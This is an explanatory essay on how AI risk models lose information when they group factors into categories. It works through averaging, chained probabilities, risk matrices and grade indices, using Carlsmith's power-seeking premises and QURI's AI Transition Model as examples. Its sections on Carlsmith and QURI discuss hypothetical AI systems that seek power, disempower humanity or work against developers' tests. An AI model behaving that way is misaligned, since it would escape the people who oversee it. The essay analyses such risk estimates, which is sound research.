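# Compressing many AI risk factors into a few categories: information loss, mislabelled categories and double counting

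## How AI risk models turn many factors into a few numbers

An AI risk model is a structured estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm and how large that harm would be. Modellers often begin with dozens of factors, such as how well AI systems write malware, how closely governments supervise developers, and how fast a health service could respond to an engineered pathogen. They group these factors into a handful of categories, give each category a single score or probability, and finish with one or two headline figures. Grouping makes the model usable, but it removes detail that someone who sees only the headline figures usually cannot recover.

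The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows on a small scale how combining many factors into one grade loses information. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded 37 indicators in six domains, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with an overall C+, or 2.66 on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Its domain grades ranged from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety. A company with a C+ in every domain would presumably also receive a C+ overall, but it would have different weaknesses and need different remedies. The index rates companies' conduct rather than the probability of harm, but risk models compress their inputs in much the same way.

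The *leaf factors* of a model are its most specific inputs, which the modeller does not break down further. In the safety index, they are the 37 indicators. An *aggregate* is a single score or category that stands for several leaf factors, such as a domain grade. The *outcome* is the model's final output. In the index it is the overall grade, and in a model of risk itself it might be the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The *aggregation rule* is the operation that turns leaf factors into an aggregate. It can be a sum, an average, a product, a maximum or an expert's overall judgement.

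*Membership* refers to which leaf factors belong to which aggregate, and it overlaps when one factor belongs to several aggregates. For example, public trust in official advice affects both how well a society withstands an epidemic and how well it resists propaganda, so a modeller could reasonably file it under either heading or both. The *compression ratio* is the number of items before a grouping step divided by the number after it. In the safety index, the ratio is 37 to 6, or about 6.2, for the step from indicators to domains, and 37 for the whole path from indicators to overall grade.

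### Index, chain and list

AI risk models take three basic forms, though real ones often combine them. In an index, the modeller scores every factor on a common scale and averages the scores. With scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the aggregate is

A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) rates how countries govern AI and publishes its formula. Of its 38 indicators, 37 fall under five dimensions. Within each dimension, the index averages the indicators into three pillar scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Government policy counts for 60% of the dimension score, enabling conditions for 30% and the engagement of civil society organisations for 10%. A country with 80 for policy, 50 for enabling conditions and 20 for civil society thus gets 48 + 15 + 2 = 65 for that dimension. The raw national score is the unweighted average of the five dimension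 scores.

The 38th indicator is a penalty for governments that have deployed AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to human rights or democratic governance. It cuts the country's score by 4% for one documented case and by up to 10% for four or more, so a raw score of 65 would fall to 62.4 or, at worst, 58.5. The penalty is meant to stop good marks elsewhere from cancelling out such a failure, although a 10% cut is still fairly mild.

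An average is only one way to combine scores, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the data do. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a tool built around the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, offers several rules for the same test results. Suppose an AI model scores 90, 80 and 10 for safety on one test item under three different conditions. Mean aggregation uses all three scores, which average 60, while worst-case aggregation uses only the 10. The dashboard can also combine the safety score s with a capability score c, using the formula s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where the user sets w. The same system, with s = 80 and c = 50, then gets a result of 80 at w = 0, about 63 at w = 0.5, and 50 at w = 1.

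The second form is the chain. Here the modeller describes a sequence of events or conditions that must all hold for the harm to occur, and multiplies their probabilities:

P(harm) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₃ | E₁ and E₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability after the first assumes that everything before it has happened. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a short example from other researchers. The example multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does. With invented values of 50%, 20% and 10%, the result is 1%.

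Murray and colleagues themselves, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, use a longer product that ends in an amount of damage. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. One hundred attackers who each try twice a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, would cause $10 million of expected damage a year. (The figures are again invented, and in practice the team puts a range on each quantity and simulates the product many times over.)

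A chain does not need numbers. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a diagram from nuclear safety engineering that traces an accident back to its causes. Its third layer has six conditions, all necessary for the catastrophe. Superintelligence must be possible through AI systems that improve themselves, someone must build the first such system, and containment must fail. Human attempts to give the system safe goals must also fail, the system must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. Barrett and Baum left the probabilities blank because they considered many parameters too uncertain to quantify without much further research.

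The last form is a list of scenario classes, which are groups of possible courses of events that the modeller treats as one item, such as "AI takeover". The modeller gives each class a probability and adds the probabilities up, so classes at 3%, 2% and 1% make a total of 6%. The total is correct only if the classes form a partition, meaning that every relevant course of events falls into exactly one class. Murray and colleagues combine a list of scenarios with chains. They divide a risk domain into scenarios by the type of attacker, the type of target and the means of attack, pick out the most relevant combinations, and build a separate chain for each.

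### Why modellers compress

The most practical reason for using only a few numbers is that expert estimates are hard to obtain. There is little historical data on harm from advanced AI, so modellers have to ask specialists for numbers, normally in a structured procedure led by an experienced facilitator. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who pointed out that few people have deep knowledge of both a risk domain and AI development. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, for example, use estimates from a panel of nine cybersecurity experts, with further values from language models (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025).

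The work also grows faster than the number of factors, because factors depend on one another. Among n factors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may need an estimate of how strongly its two members move together. Jackson and colleagues note that five parameters make 10 pairs and ten make 45. By the same formula, 22 parameters make 231 pairs and seven make 21, so a modeller who groups 22 factors into seven has about nine tenths fewer pairs to consider, although the dependencies between the original factors remain. In most current models, modellers avoid this work by assuming that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues regard as rarely justified.

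A better argument for compression than saving effort is that a finely divided model needs more data and stronger assumptions. Where the evidence is thin, each extra factor may add little more than another guess. Participants in the workshop doubted that more complexity was worthwhile with present data, since it can give a false sense of accuracy and make results hypersensitive to poorly grounded assumptions. On this view, a coarse model sometimes better reflects how much is known. That seems right, but it supports only having few categories and doesn't show which factors should share one.

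Having fewer categories also makes a model easier to use in discussion. People can organise a meeting around six boxes on a page, but hardly anyone can keep 231 links in mind. Barrett and Baum thought that their diagram could help people communicate even without numbers, because it shows what could happen, where the main uncertainties are and which early events are worth watching.

Finally, decisions often depend on whether a risk exceeds a threshold, and checking this requires a number. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator, which requires that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 aircraft-years. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers model the risk, independent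 experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. Most current AI thresholds are too vague for this. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift", a phrase developers use for assistance with biological weapons. They consider the concern sound but say nobody has quantified it.

Participants at the same workshop came close to agreeing that the field needs several models rather than one. Judging whether risk has passed a threshold requires a model that is clear near that threshold. To find the countermeasure that would reduce risk most, analysts need a model that keeps the causal paths separate. The acceptable amount of compression therefore depends on how the number will be used.

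### The AI Transition Model

The AI Transition Model, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), goes through every stage of compression in turn. QURI is a small organisation best known for software that helps researchers make numerical estimates. At the bottom of the model are 22 leaf factors, exposure to biological threats among them. QURI groups these into seven aggregates, which it calls root factors. The root factors bear on three scenario classes, one of them AI takeover, and the classes divide further into nine variants. At the top are two outcomes, one of which is existential catastrophe. (QURI has changed some of the categories over time.)

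| Step | Items before | Items after | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf factors to root factors | 22 | 7 | 3.1 |
| Root factors to scenario classes | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Scenario classes to outcomes | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Leaf factors to outcomes | 22 | 2 | 11 |

The first three ratios multiply to give the fourth. A compression ratio counts items and does not measure *information loss*, meaning the differences between situations that matter for the outcome but no longer show in the aggregate. The ratios therefore don't show that the model discards ten elevenths of the information that went into it.

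If three leaf factors always rise and fall together, anyone who knows one of them knows the other two, so averaging all three has a ratio of 3 and loses no information. Some AI capabilities may come close to this. Jackson and colleagues expect a system that is useful for creating malware to be useful for evading detection as well. Averaging two factors has a ratio of only 2, but the loss is serious if they vary separately and either can cause a disaster on its own once it is high enough. Scores of 90 and 10 average 50, as do scores of 50 and 50, although only the first pair may be near disaster.

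The ratio also depends on how finely the modeller divides the inputs. If QURI split exposure to biological threats into five kinds of pathogen, the model would have 26 leaf factors and still two outcomes, so the overall ratio would be 13. Counting variants instead of scenario classes lowers the ratio. Seven root factors then lead to nine variants, a ratio of less than 1, even though the model adds no information between the two.

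The AI Transition Model's pages are drafts that QURI produced with the help of AI, and the site's owners say they have not actively maintained the site since May 2026. Any percentage or grade on the site without a citation may well be a language model's guess. The model is therefore useful as an example of how such models are structured, because it has all the layers and few enough parts to count, but it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

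### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of premises in the field is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which sets out six premises for the conclusion that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and gives each premise a probability. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world (advanced capability), make and carry out plans (agentic planning), and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would lead to (strategic awareness).

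| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
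| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two to cover catastrophes from power-seeking AI that do not fit all six premises. He also asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. Using his low estimates throughout gave a result of about 1%, and using his high estimates gave about 40%.

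Carlsmith's report gives the probability of each premise and the rule for combining them, so a reader who disagrees with a number can recalculate the total. Someone who puts the first premise at 90% and accepts the rest gets about 7%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. His estimate had at least doubled, and readers cannot tell whether he now expected APS systems sooner, thought they would be harder to make safe, or had less confidence in society's ability to correct its mistakes.

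A good deal of compression also happens before any number is assigned. Before giving 40% for premise 3, Carlsmith discusses how far developers could control a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances, how little they may understand of its workings, and what happens if it actively works against their tests. He doesn't give each consideration its own number but weighs them together to reach one figure, so the aggregation rule is his judgement. Counting six premises and one outcome gives a ratio of 6, but this omits the far more numerous considerations in the prose that act as leaf factors.

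An appendix to the report compresses the argument further, to three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%); safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%); and deployed systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. But the last three premises of the long version multiply to 25%, while the single premise that replaces them is given 20%. These two figures assume slightly different conditions, since the short version no longer assumes strong incentives, but the gap illustrates how similar totals can hide differences in the estimates behind them.

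The agreement between the totals is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith had grown used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent. He did not think the exercise did much to prevent bias. Critics object that multiplying many premises can make an estimate too low. Carlsmith acknowledged this worry but also warned that an argument with very few premises can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

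## What averages, bands and grades leave out

Combining factors does not always lose information. An aggregate loses nothing if the outcome depends on the leaf factors only through that aggregate. With Y for the outcome, x₁ to xₙ for the leaf factors and A for the aggregate, the condition is

P(Y | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(Y | A).

Someone who knows A could not then improve their forecast of Y by also learning the separate factors. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*.

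In the attack chain of Murray and colleagues, for example, 100 attackers who each try twice a year make 200 attempts, as do 50 who each try four times. If every attempt has the same chance of success and does the same damage, expected damage is also the same, so a modeller estimating it can replace the two factors with "attempts per year". But someone who wants to know how many arrests would end the attacks still needs the number of attackers.

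An average of scores is enough to judge overall risk only under fairly special conditions. If the factors carry equal weight, either a one-point fall in any factor must always exactly offset the harm from a one-point rise in any other, whatever the starting scores, or the factors must rise and fall together. AI risk factors will often meet neither condition.

### Two worlds with the same average

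Suppose a modeller scores four kinds of exposure to AI misuse from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The average is 30 whether the scores are 90, 10, 10 and 10 or all four are 30.

Suppose that an exposure with score s yields 0.1 × (s/100)³ expected catastrophes over some fixed period. A score of 30 then yields 0.0027 and a score of 90 yields 0.0729, so tripling the score multiplies the harm by 27. The total is 0.073 in the lopsided world and 0.011 in the even world. The lopsided world is therefore nearly seven times as dangerous, although both worlds have the same average score.

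The cubic formula is invented, and nobody knows the true curve for any AI risk. But any curve that bends upwards would give the lopsided world more total harm. The example also assumes that each exposure does its harm separately, and interactions between exposures would cause further information loss.

The *law of total variance* measures how much an aggregate leaves out across a whole range of possible worlds:

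Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | A]) + E[Var(Y | A)].

E[Y | A] is the average outcome among worlds with the same aggregate score, so Var(E[Y | A]) is the variation the score explains. The other term, E[Var(Y | A)], is the average variation left among worlds with the same score. Y should be the expected number of catastrophes given all the leaf factors. If it were the actual number, the remaining variation would also include chance, which a more detailed model could not remove.

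If the lopsided and even worlds are the only two possibilities and are equally likely, the average explains none of the variance in Y, because it is 30 in both. A fairer test adds two worlds that average 60. One has scores of 60, 60, 60 and 60 and a total of 0.086 expected catastrophes, and the other has scores of 90, 90, 30 and 30 and a total of 0.151. If all four worlds are equally likely, the variance of Y is about 0.0025, and the average leaves 41% of it unexplained.

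That percentage depends on which worlds the modeller considers and how likely each one is. If lopsided worlds were very rare, the average would lose much less information. The formula also counts only losses relative to the leaf factors in the model, so it leaves out any factor that nobody recorded. And a share of variance can be a poor guide to a decision that depends on a threshold. If society tolerated up to 0.05 expected catastrophes, the even world would pass and the lopsided world would fail, but a regulator who saw only the average could not tell them apart.

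No later step in the model can repair this. Both worlds leave the averaging step as the number 30, and any further calculation that uses only that number must give the same result for both. Information theorists express the point as the *data processing inequality*. If a modeller computes B from A alone, then

I(Y; B) ≤ I(Y; A),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. To tell the worlds apart again, the modeller has to go back to the leaf factors or bring in new evidence. In a model with several layers, such as the AI Transition Model, a loss in the lowest layer therefore affects everything above it. An expert who sets a probability at the top escapes the limit only by drawing on something other than the scores from the layer below.

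### Mean, product or maximum

The average fails in the example because it allows *compensation*, where a good score on one factor cancels a bad score on another. Aggregation rules differ in how much compensation they allow. One such rule, the geometric mean, is the nth root of the product of n scores, so it ranks worlds in the same order as the product.

| Exposure scores | Expected catastrophes | Mean | Geometric mean | Maximum |
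|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 10, 10, 10 | 0.073 | 30 | 17.3 | 90 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0.011 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 0.086 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90, 90, 30, 30 | 0.151 | 60 | 52.0 | 90 |

The geometric mean ranks the lopsided and even worlds in the wrong order, at 17.3 and 30, because the lopsided world's three low scores pull the product down. By the variance formula it still loses no information, since it gives the four worlds four different values and a reader with the whole table could match each value to its world. But people expect a higher risk score to mean more danger, and the variance formula doesn't measure whether it does.

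The maximum gets the same pair right, scoring the two worlds 90 and 30. But it is also unreliable. It ranks the world with scores of 90, 10, 10 and 10 above the world with four scores of 60, even though the second is slightly more dangerous. It also gives 90 to both worlds that contain a 90, although one is twice as dangerous as the other. Across the four worlds, it leaves 31% of the variance unexplained.

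A rule that loses nothing does exist for this example. The modeller cubes the scores, averages the cubes and takes the cube root, which gives 56.8, 30, 60 and 72.3 for the four rows. These values are in the right order, and the expected number of catastrophes follows from them exactly. The rule belongs to a family of *power means*:

M = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and as p grows without limit it approaches the maximum. Choosing p means judging how strongly the worst factors dominate. A modeller who takes a plain average also makes this judgement, perhaps without noticing, because a plain average sets p to 1.

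The product is the right summary when harm requires several conditions to hold at once. If the same numbers are the probabilities of four such conditions, each given the ones before it, the probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009 in the lopsided case and 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 in the even case. Harm is nine times as likely in the even case, so the geometric mean ranks the two correctly and the maximum does not. Barrett and Baum's fault tree, with its six necessary conditions, is a model of this type.

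The rule for combining factors has to match how they cause harm. If one bad factor is enough for disaster, the combined score should depend mostly on the worst factors, as it does with a maximum or a sum of steeply rising terms. A product is right when disaster requires every factor. The plain average is probably the most common choice, but it suits neither case.

The geometric mean's ranking also depends on the direction of the scale. If the modeller turns the exposures into safety scores by subtracting them from 100, the lopsided world has scores of 10, 90, 90 and 90, and the even world has four scores of 70. The geometric means are then about 52 and 70, so the geometric mean, which failed on the danger scale, correctly ranks the lopsided world as less safe. The ordinary mean is 70 in both worlds and still does not separate them.

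QURI's descriptions of its root factors are hard to reconcile with averaging. *Misalignment Potential*, the likelihood that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, combines factors such as human oversight and how well people can interpret a system's workings. QURI writes that "no single factor is sufficient" to close the gap in safety. If safety requires every component, the danger remains when any one of them is missing. An average would let excellent interpretability make up for absent oversight, whereas a product or minimum of the safety scores would not.

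Misuse seems to call for similar treatment, because closing three of four routes to catastrophe still leaves one open. *Misuse Potential*, another of QURI's Longterm Wiki pages, says that high misuse potential means more such routes, even if AI systems are well aligned.

### Rounding into bands

Many modellers go further and round their numbers into bands such as low, medium and high. The usual tool is the risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and severity along the other, in which each cell has a colour or a priority level. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox noted that organisations use these grids in areas as different as terrorism and highway construction, but that little research had rigorously checked whether they improve decisions. He compared the matrices' ratings mathematically with quantitative risk (probability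 multiplied by severity) and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

Cox set three conditions for a matrix with green cells for the lowest risks and red cells for the highest. Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009), a blog post on his theorem, gives each of them in a line:

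- *Weak consistency*: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness*: a small change in probability or severity does not carry a risk straight from green to red.
- *Consistent colouring*: risks of equal size have the same colour, as far as possible.

The last condition has to be qualified because the cells are rectangles, and risks of equal size lie along a curve. A likely but mild harm can be as large a risk as an unlikely but severe one, and the cells' straight borders cannot follow the curve that connects them.

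The conditions restrict a matrix a good deal. For instance, a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose the two lie side by side, with severity increasing up the page. The quantitative risk along their common edge then increases from bottom to top. A risk just inside the red cell near the bottom is therefore smaller than one just inside the green cell near the top, which violates weak consistency.

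A matrix that meets the conditions also cannot have a red cell in the lowest band of probability or severity if that band starts at zero, because the cell would include risks close to zero. Such a matrix cannot give the top rating to human extinction with a "very low" probability, because that band includes both a chance of one in a hundred and a chance of one in a trillion.

Even a two-by-two risk matrix can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. Suppose the matrix divides probability into two bands at 50% and damage into two bands at $50 million. A risk is low if it falls in the lower band for both, high if it falls in the upper band for both, and medium otherwise. A 45% chance of losing $45 million is then a low risk, with an expected loss of about $20 million, while a 55% chance of losing $10 million is a medium risk, with an expected loss of only $5.5 million.

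The errors become systematic if likelier events tend to do less damage. Consider risks whose probability in per cent and damage in millions of dollars add up to 75. A 40% chance of losing $35 million is rated low, with an expected loss of $14 million. A 60% chance of losing $15 million and a 15% chance of losing $60 million are both rated medium, although each has an expected loss of only $9 million. Among all such risks, those rated low have expected losses of at least $12.5 million, and those rated medium have expected losses of at most $12.5 million. Someone who used the ratings to decide which of two differently rated risks was larger would almost always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such circumstances.

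The line is an extreme case, and a looser relation between probability and damage would produce fewer errors. But many situations combine frequent small risks with rare large ones, as an earlier Eight to Late post (2009) pointed out. AI risk probably does too, with chatbot errors at one end and catastrophes at the other.

Risk matrices can be worse in practice than they need to be. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reported on a review of published papers that used them. Most of the papers had coloured their cells inconsistently, and some red cells stood for smaller risks than some yellow ones. There is no scientific method for setting the bands, so many practitioners took them from company documents.

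Defenders of coarse bands reply that precise numbers would be worse when data are poor. Even *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), a critical review, acknowledges that people praise matrices most when they have little or no data. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Because nobody has failure statistics for unprecedented events, they ask assessors for an order of magnitude and argue that this reduces false precision.

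This is a good argument for bands as inputs. An assessor who cannot tell a 2% chance from an 8% chance should be free to answer "between 1% and 10%". It is a much weaker argument for combining two bands into a single level. If the probability is between 1% and 10% and the damage is between $10 million and $200 million, the expected loss is between $100,000 and $20 million. The top of that range is 200 times the bottom, which accurately reflects what the assessor knows, but a cell marked "medium" hides this width. The label also depends on sharp cutoffs, so 9% and 11% can fall into different bands although no expert could tell them apart.

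### A report card for AI systems

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapted a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the risk of rare accidents. Their tool is a spreadsheet workbook, which was still an early test version when they described it. For each aspect of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects or its access to other systems, assessors write scenarios in which that aspect leads to harm. They then give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels.

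Severity level 1 begins at one death or $10 million of damage, and severity level 6 begins at 500 million deaths. Each likelihood level except the lowest covers a factor of ten, and level 8 runs from 1 in 10 to certainty. A fixed table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The workbook combines estimates differently at different stages, and its rules mostly fit the way harm arises. Within a scenario, assessors combine the probabilities of successive steps, in simple cases by multiplying them, because the harm requires every step. Each group of aspects then receives the highest risk level among its scenarios, and the overall total is the highest level anywhere in the assessment, so a safe aspect cannot offset a dangerous one. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging would not dilute the most dangerous pathways. If assessors in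 a team still disagree after discussing their reasons, the workbook uses the highest estimate.

The conversion table still produces the kind of reversals Cox described. The scenarios below are invented, but the bands and risk levels come from the published tables.

| Deaths if it happens | Probability | Expected deaths | Severity level | Likelihood level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 250 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
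| 25 | 1 in 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 800 | 1 in 8 | 100 | 3 | 8 | 7 |

The scenario with three million deaths has the worst outcome and the most expected deaths, but it receives the lowest risk level because the bands are so wide. Severity level 4 runs from 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths, so a scenario near the top of both its bands gets the same risk level as one near the bottom of both. The cells at risk level 4 range from 0.01 to 350 expected deaths. A deliberate policy of giving extra weight to catastrophes cannot explain the low rating, because it would raise the scenario's risk level.

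Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that risk levels could trigger responses such as compulsory safeguards or a halt to deployment. If a regulator ordered a halt at level 7, it would stop deployment over the scenario with 800 deaths but not over the one with three million.

The table works well at the extremes. Every scenario at risk level 9 has at least 350,000 expected deaths and every scenario at level 0 has fewer than 0.01, so the top and bottom levels easily meet Cox's condition of weak consistency. The table also sensibly addresses his point about the lowest probability band, which starts at zero, by giving every scenario in that band a 0 whatever its severity.

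However, there is a gap just above that band. The lowest likelihood level ends at 1 in a trillion and the next begins at 1 in 100 million, so a probability of 1 in a billion has no level. For a global catastrophe, one of the two neighbouring levels gives a risk level of 6 and the other gives 0.

Taking the maximum also discards the number of dangerous scenarios. An AI system with ten separate scenarios like the last one in the table has 1,000 expected deaths instead of 100, but its total is still 7. This matters less when the worst scenario accounts for most of the harm, as it often will because the levels are so broad. Its level is then a fair guide to the sum.

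The maximum also tends to rise with the effort assessors put in. Suppose every scenario for a system belongs at level 5, but assessors have a one in ten chance of rating each one a level too high. With five scenarios, the chance that the total comes out too high is 41%. With fifty, it is over 99%. Totals for two AI systems are therefore comparable only if the assessments were about equally thorough. The workbook helps by giving each assessment a code for how deep it went.

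Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single figure for a whole system loses critical information, so their report card shows a level for every group of aspects and regroups the scenarios under six kinds of damage to society, including failure of infrastructure and breakdown of governance. The workbook also produces a grid showing the number of scenarios in each cell and a log of the reasoning behind each estimate. A reader with all of these can recover much of the lost information, but needs the log to find where in its band a scenario lies.

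### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index allows far more compensation. To score a domain, each reviewer studies the evidence and gives the company one letter grade. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators, so reviewers can emphasise whatever they consider critical. The domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall grade is a plain average of the six domain scores.

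Within a domain, reviewers can refuse to let strengths offset a weakness. For example, a reviewer who regards a missing whistleblower policy as disqualifying can fail a company on governance whatever its other merits. But a point gained in one domain always makes up for a point lost in another.

Anthropic's D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, corresponds to a score of at least 1.3 and below 1.7. If that score fell to zero, the company's overall score would drop from 2.66 to about 2.4, and it would keep its C+. If existential safety counted for half of the total instead of a sixth, Anthropic would score between 2.1 and 2.3, which is a C. If the worst domain decided the grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would share first place with a D+, Google DeepMind would have a D, and the other six companies would fail, compared with three under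 the published rule.

None of these rules is correct for every purpose. An average is a defensible summary of how responsibly a company behaves in general, but it is a misleading sign of whether the company could prevent a catastrophe, because a company can raise its average by publishing a system's instructions, which does nothing to control a system that ignores them.

Equal weights for domains also mean unequal weights for indicators. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain equally, each one on existential safety would count for 1/24 of the overall score and each one on information sharing for 1/60. Reviewers do not have to weigh them equally, so the true weights are unknown and may differ from one reviewer to the next. (Closely related indicators can give one underlying trait extra weight as well.)

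Each final letter grade covers a band of scores, so it can hide differences within the band and make a small change across a boundary look large. The published grades are consistent with rounding down, with a C+ covering scores from 2.3 to just below 2.7. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.67 and OpenAI 2.31, a difference of 0.36 points, and both received a C+. In July 2026, OpenAI's score was 0.03 points lower, at 2.28, and its grade dropped to a C.

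A change that small may not reflect any change in OpenAI's conduct. Between the two editions, the institute added one indicator on safety incidents and one on military use to the current harms domain, and a new reviewer joined the panel. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so the difference between a company's scores in two domains may also partly reflect who graded them.

The report includes the evidence for each indicator, so readers can apply their own weights. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its indicators omit some important practices. For example, it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a domain score of 2.0 came from a panel that agreed on a C or one that split between an A and an F.

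## Lost links between factors, and the effect of acting on an aggregate

A detailed risk model includes a value for each factor, as well as links that show which outcomes each factor affects and how the factors influence one another. Grouping factors removes many of these links. The loss matters most to people who use a model to choose policies, because a policy that changes one factor affects outcomes only through that factor's links.

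### Twenty-one scores for 198 possible links

Any of the 22 leaf factors in the AI Transition Model could affect any of its nine scenario variants, which makes 22 × 9 = 198 possible links. QURI's impact table scores the effect of each of the seven root factors on each of the three scenario classes, so it contains 21 scores. A reader who sees that a root factor strongly affects a scenario class cannot tell which leaf factor is responsible or which variant becomes more likely. Many of the 198 links are presumably weak or absent, so the table may lose less information than the difference between 198 and 21 suggests.

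QURI marks four of the 21 scores "mixed". Leaf factors with opposite effects would produce this mark. Suppose a root factor contains two leaf factors. A one-point rise in one makes AI takeover 0.3 percentage points more likely, and a one-point rise in the other makes it 0.3 points less likely. The effects add up to zero, but a policy aimed at either leaf factor alone would change the risk. "Mixed" is a better entry than zero because it warns the reader, but it doesn't show how large the effects are or where they come from. A single leaf factor could also lead to a "mixed" score if it made one variant of a scenario more likely and another less likely.

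The other 17 scores can also hide opposite effects. If one member of a root factor raises the risk by 5 points and another lowers it by 1, the total is an increase of 4, and readers of the table can't tell that part of the root factor is protective.

The layered model also leaves out the influence of leaf factors on one another. The 22 factors form 231 pairs, so there are 462 possible influences if direction counts. QURI shows influences of this kind in a separate map of 22 parameters. That map includes feedback loops, where a change in one parameter affects others and eventually affects the first one again. The layered model cannot contain such loops because its arrows run only upwards, from leaf factors towards outcomes. To take an invented example of a loop, fiercer competition between developers might shorten safety tests, which might lead to more accidents, and the accidents might cause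 public pressure that slows the competition.

Loops can greatly change the size of an effect. Suppose a one-point rise in a parameter returns as a further rise of g points after one trip round the loop. For g between −1 and 1, the total rise is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

The original change doubles if g = 0.5 and grows fivefold if g = 0.8. A loop that works against the change, with g = −0.5, shrinks it to two thirds. If g is 1 or more, the change keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. An expert who fills in an impact table could allow for loops by judgement, but readers could not tell whether the expert had done so or work out what would happen if a policy broke the loop.

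### When merged states still predict the future

Some risk models describe the world as moving between a small number of states, with a fixed probability for each move. Such a model is a *Markov chain* if the probabilities depend only on the present state and not on how the world got there. Merging two states into one often produces a state whose probabilities are not fixed, although modellers usually hope they will be.

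Suppose "racing" between AI developers covers a mild state with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and a severe state with a 9% chance. If the two states are equally likely, the merged chance is 5%. If the mild state has a 90% probability, the merged chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.8%. The yearly risk of "racing" therefore varies with the probability of each state, which the merged model no longer includes.

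The mix also changes with time. Suppose the world stays in its starting state, and both states were equally likely at the start. A severe race is more likely to end in catastrophe early, so each year without one is evidence that the race is mild. After ten such years, the probability of the severe state has fallen from 50% to about 30%, and the merged yearly risk has fallen from 5% to 3.4%, although neither state has become safer. A model with a constant 5% yearly risk would give a 40% chance of catastrophe within ten years, but the correct figure is 35%. If the starting mix was 90% mild and 10% severe, it is only 15%.

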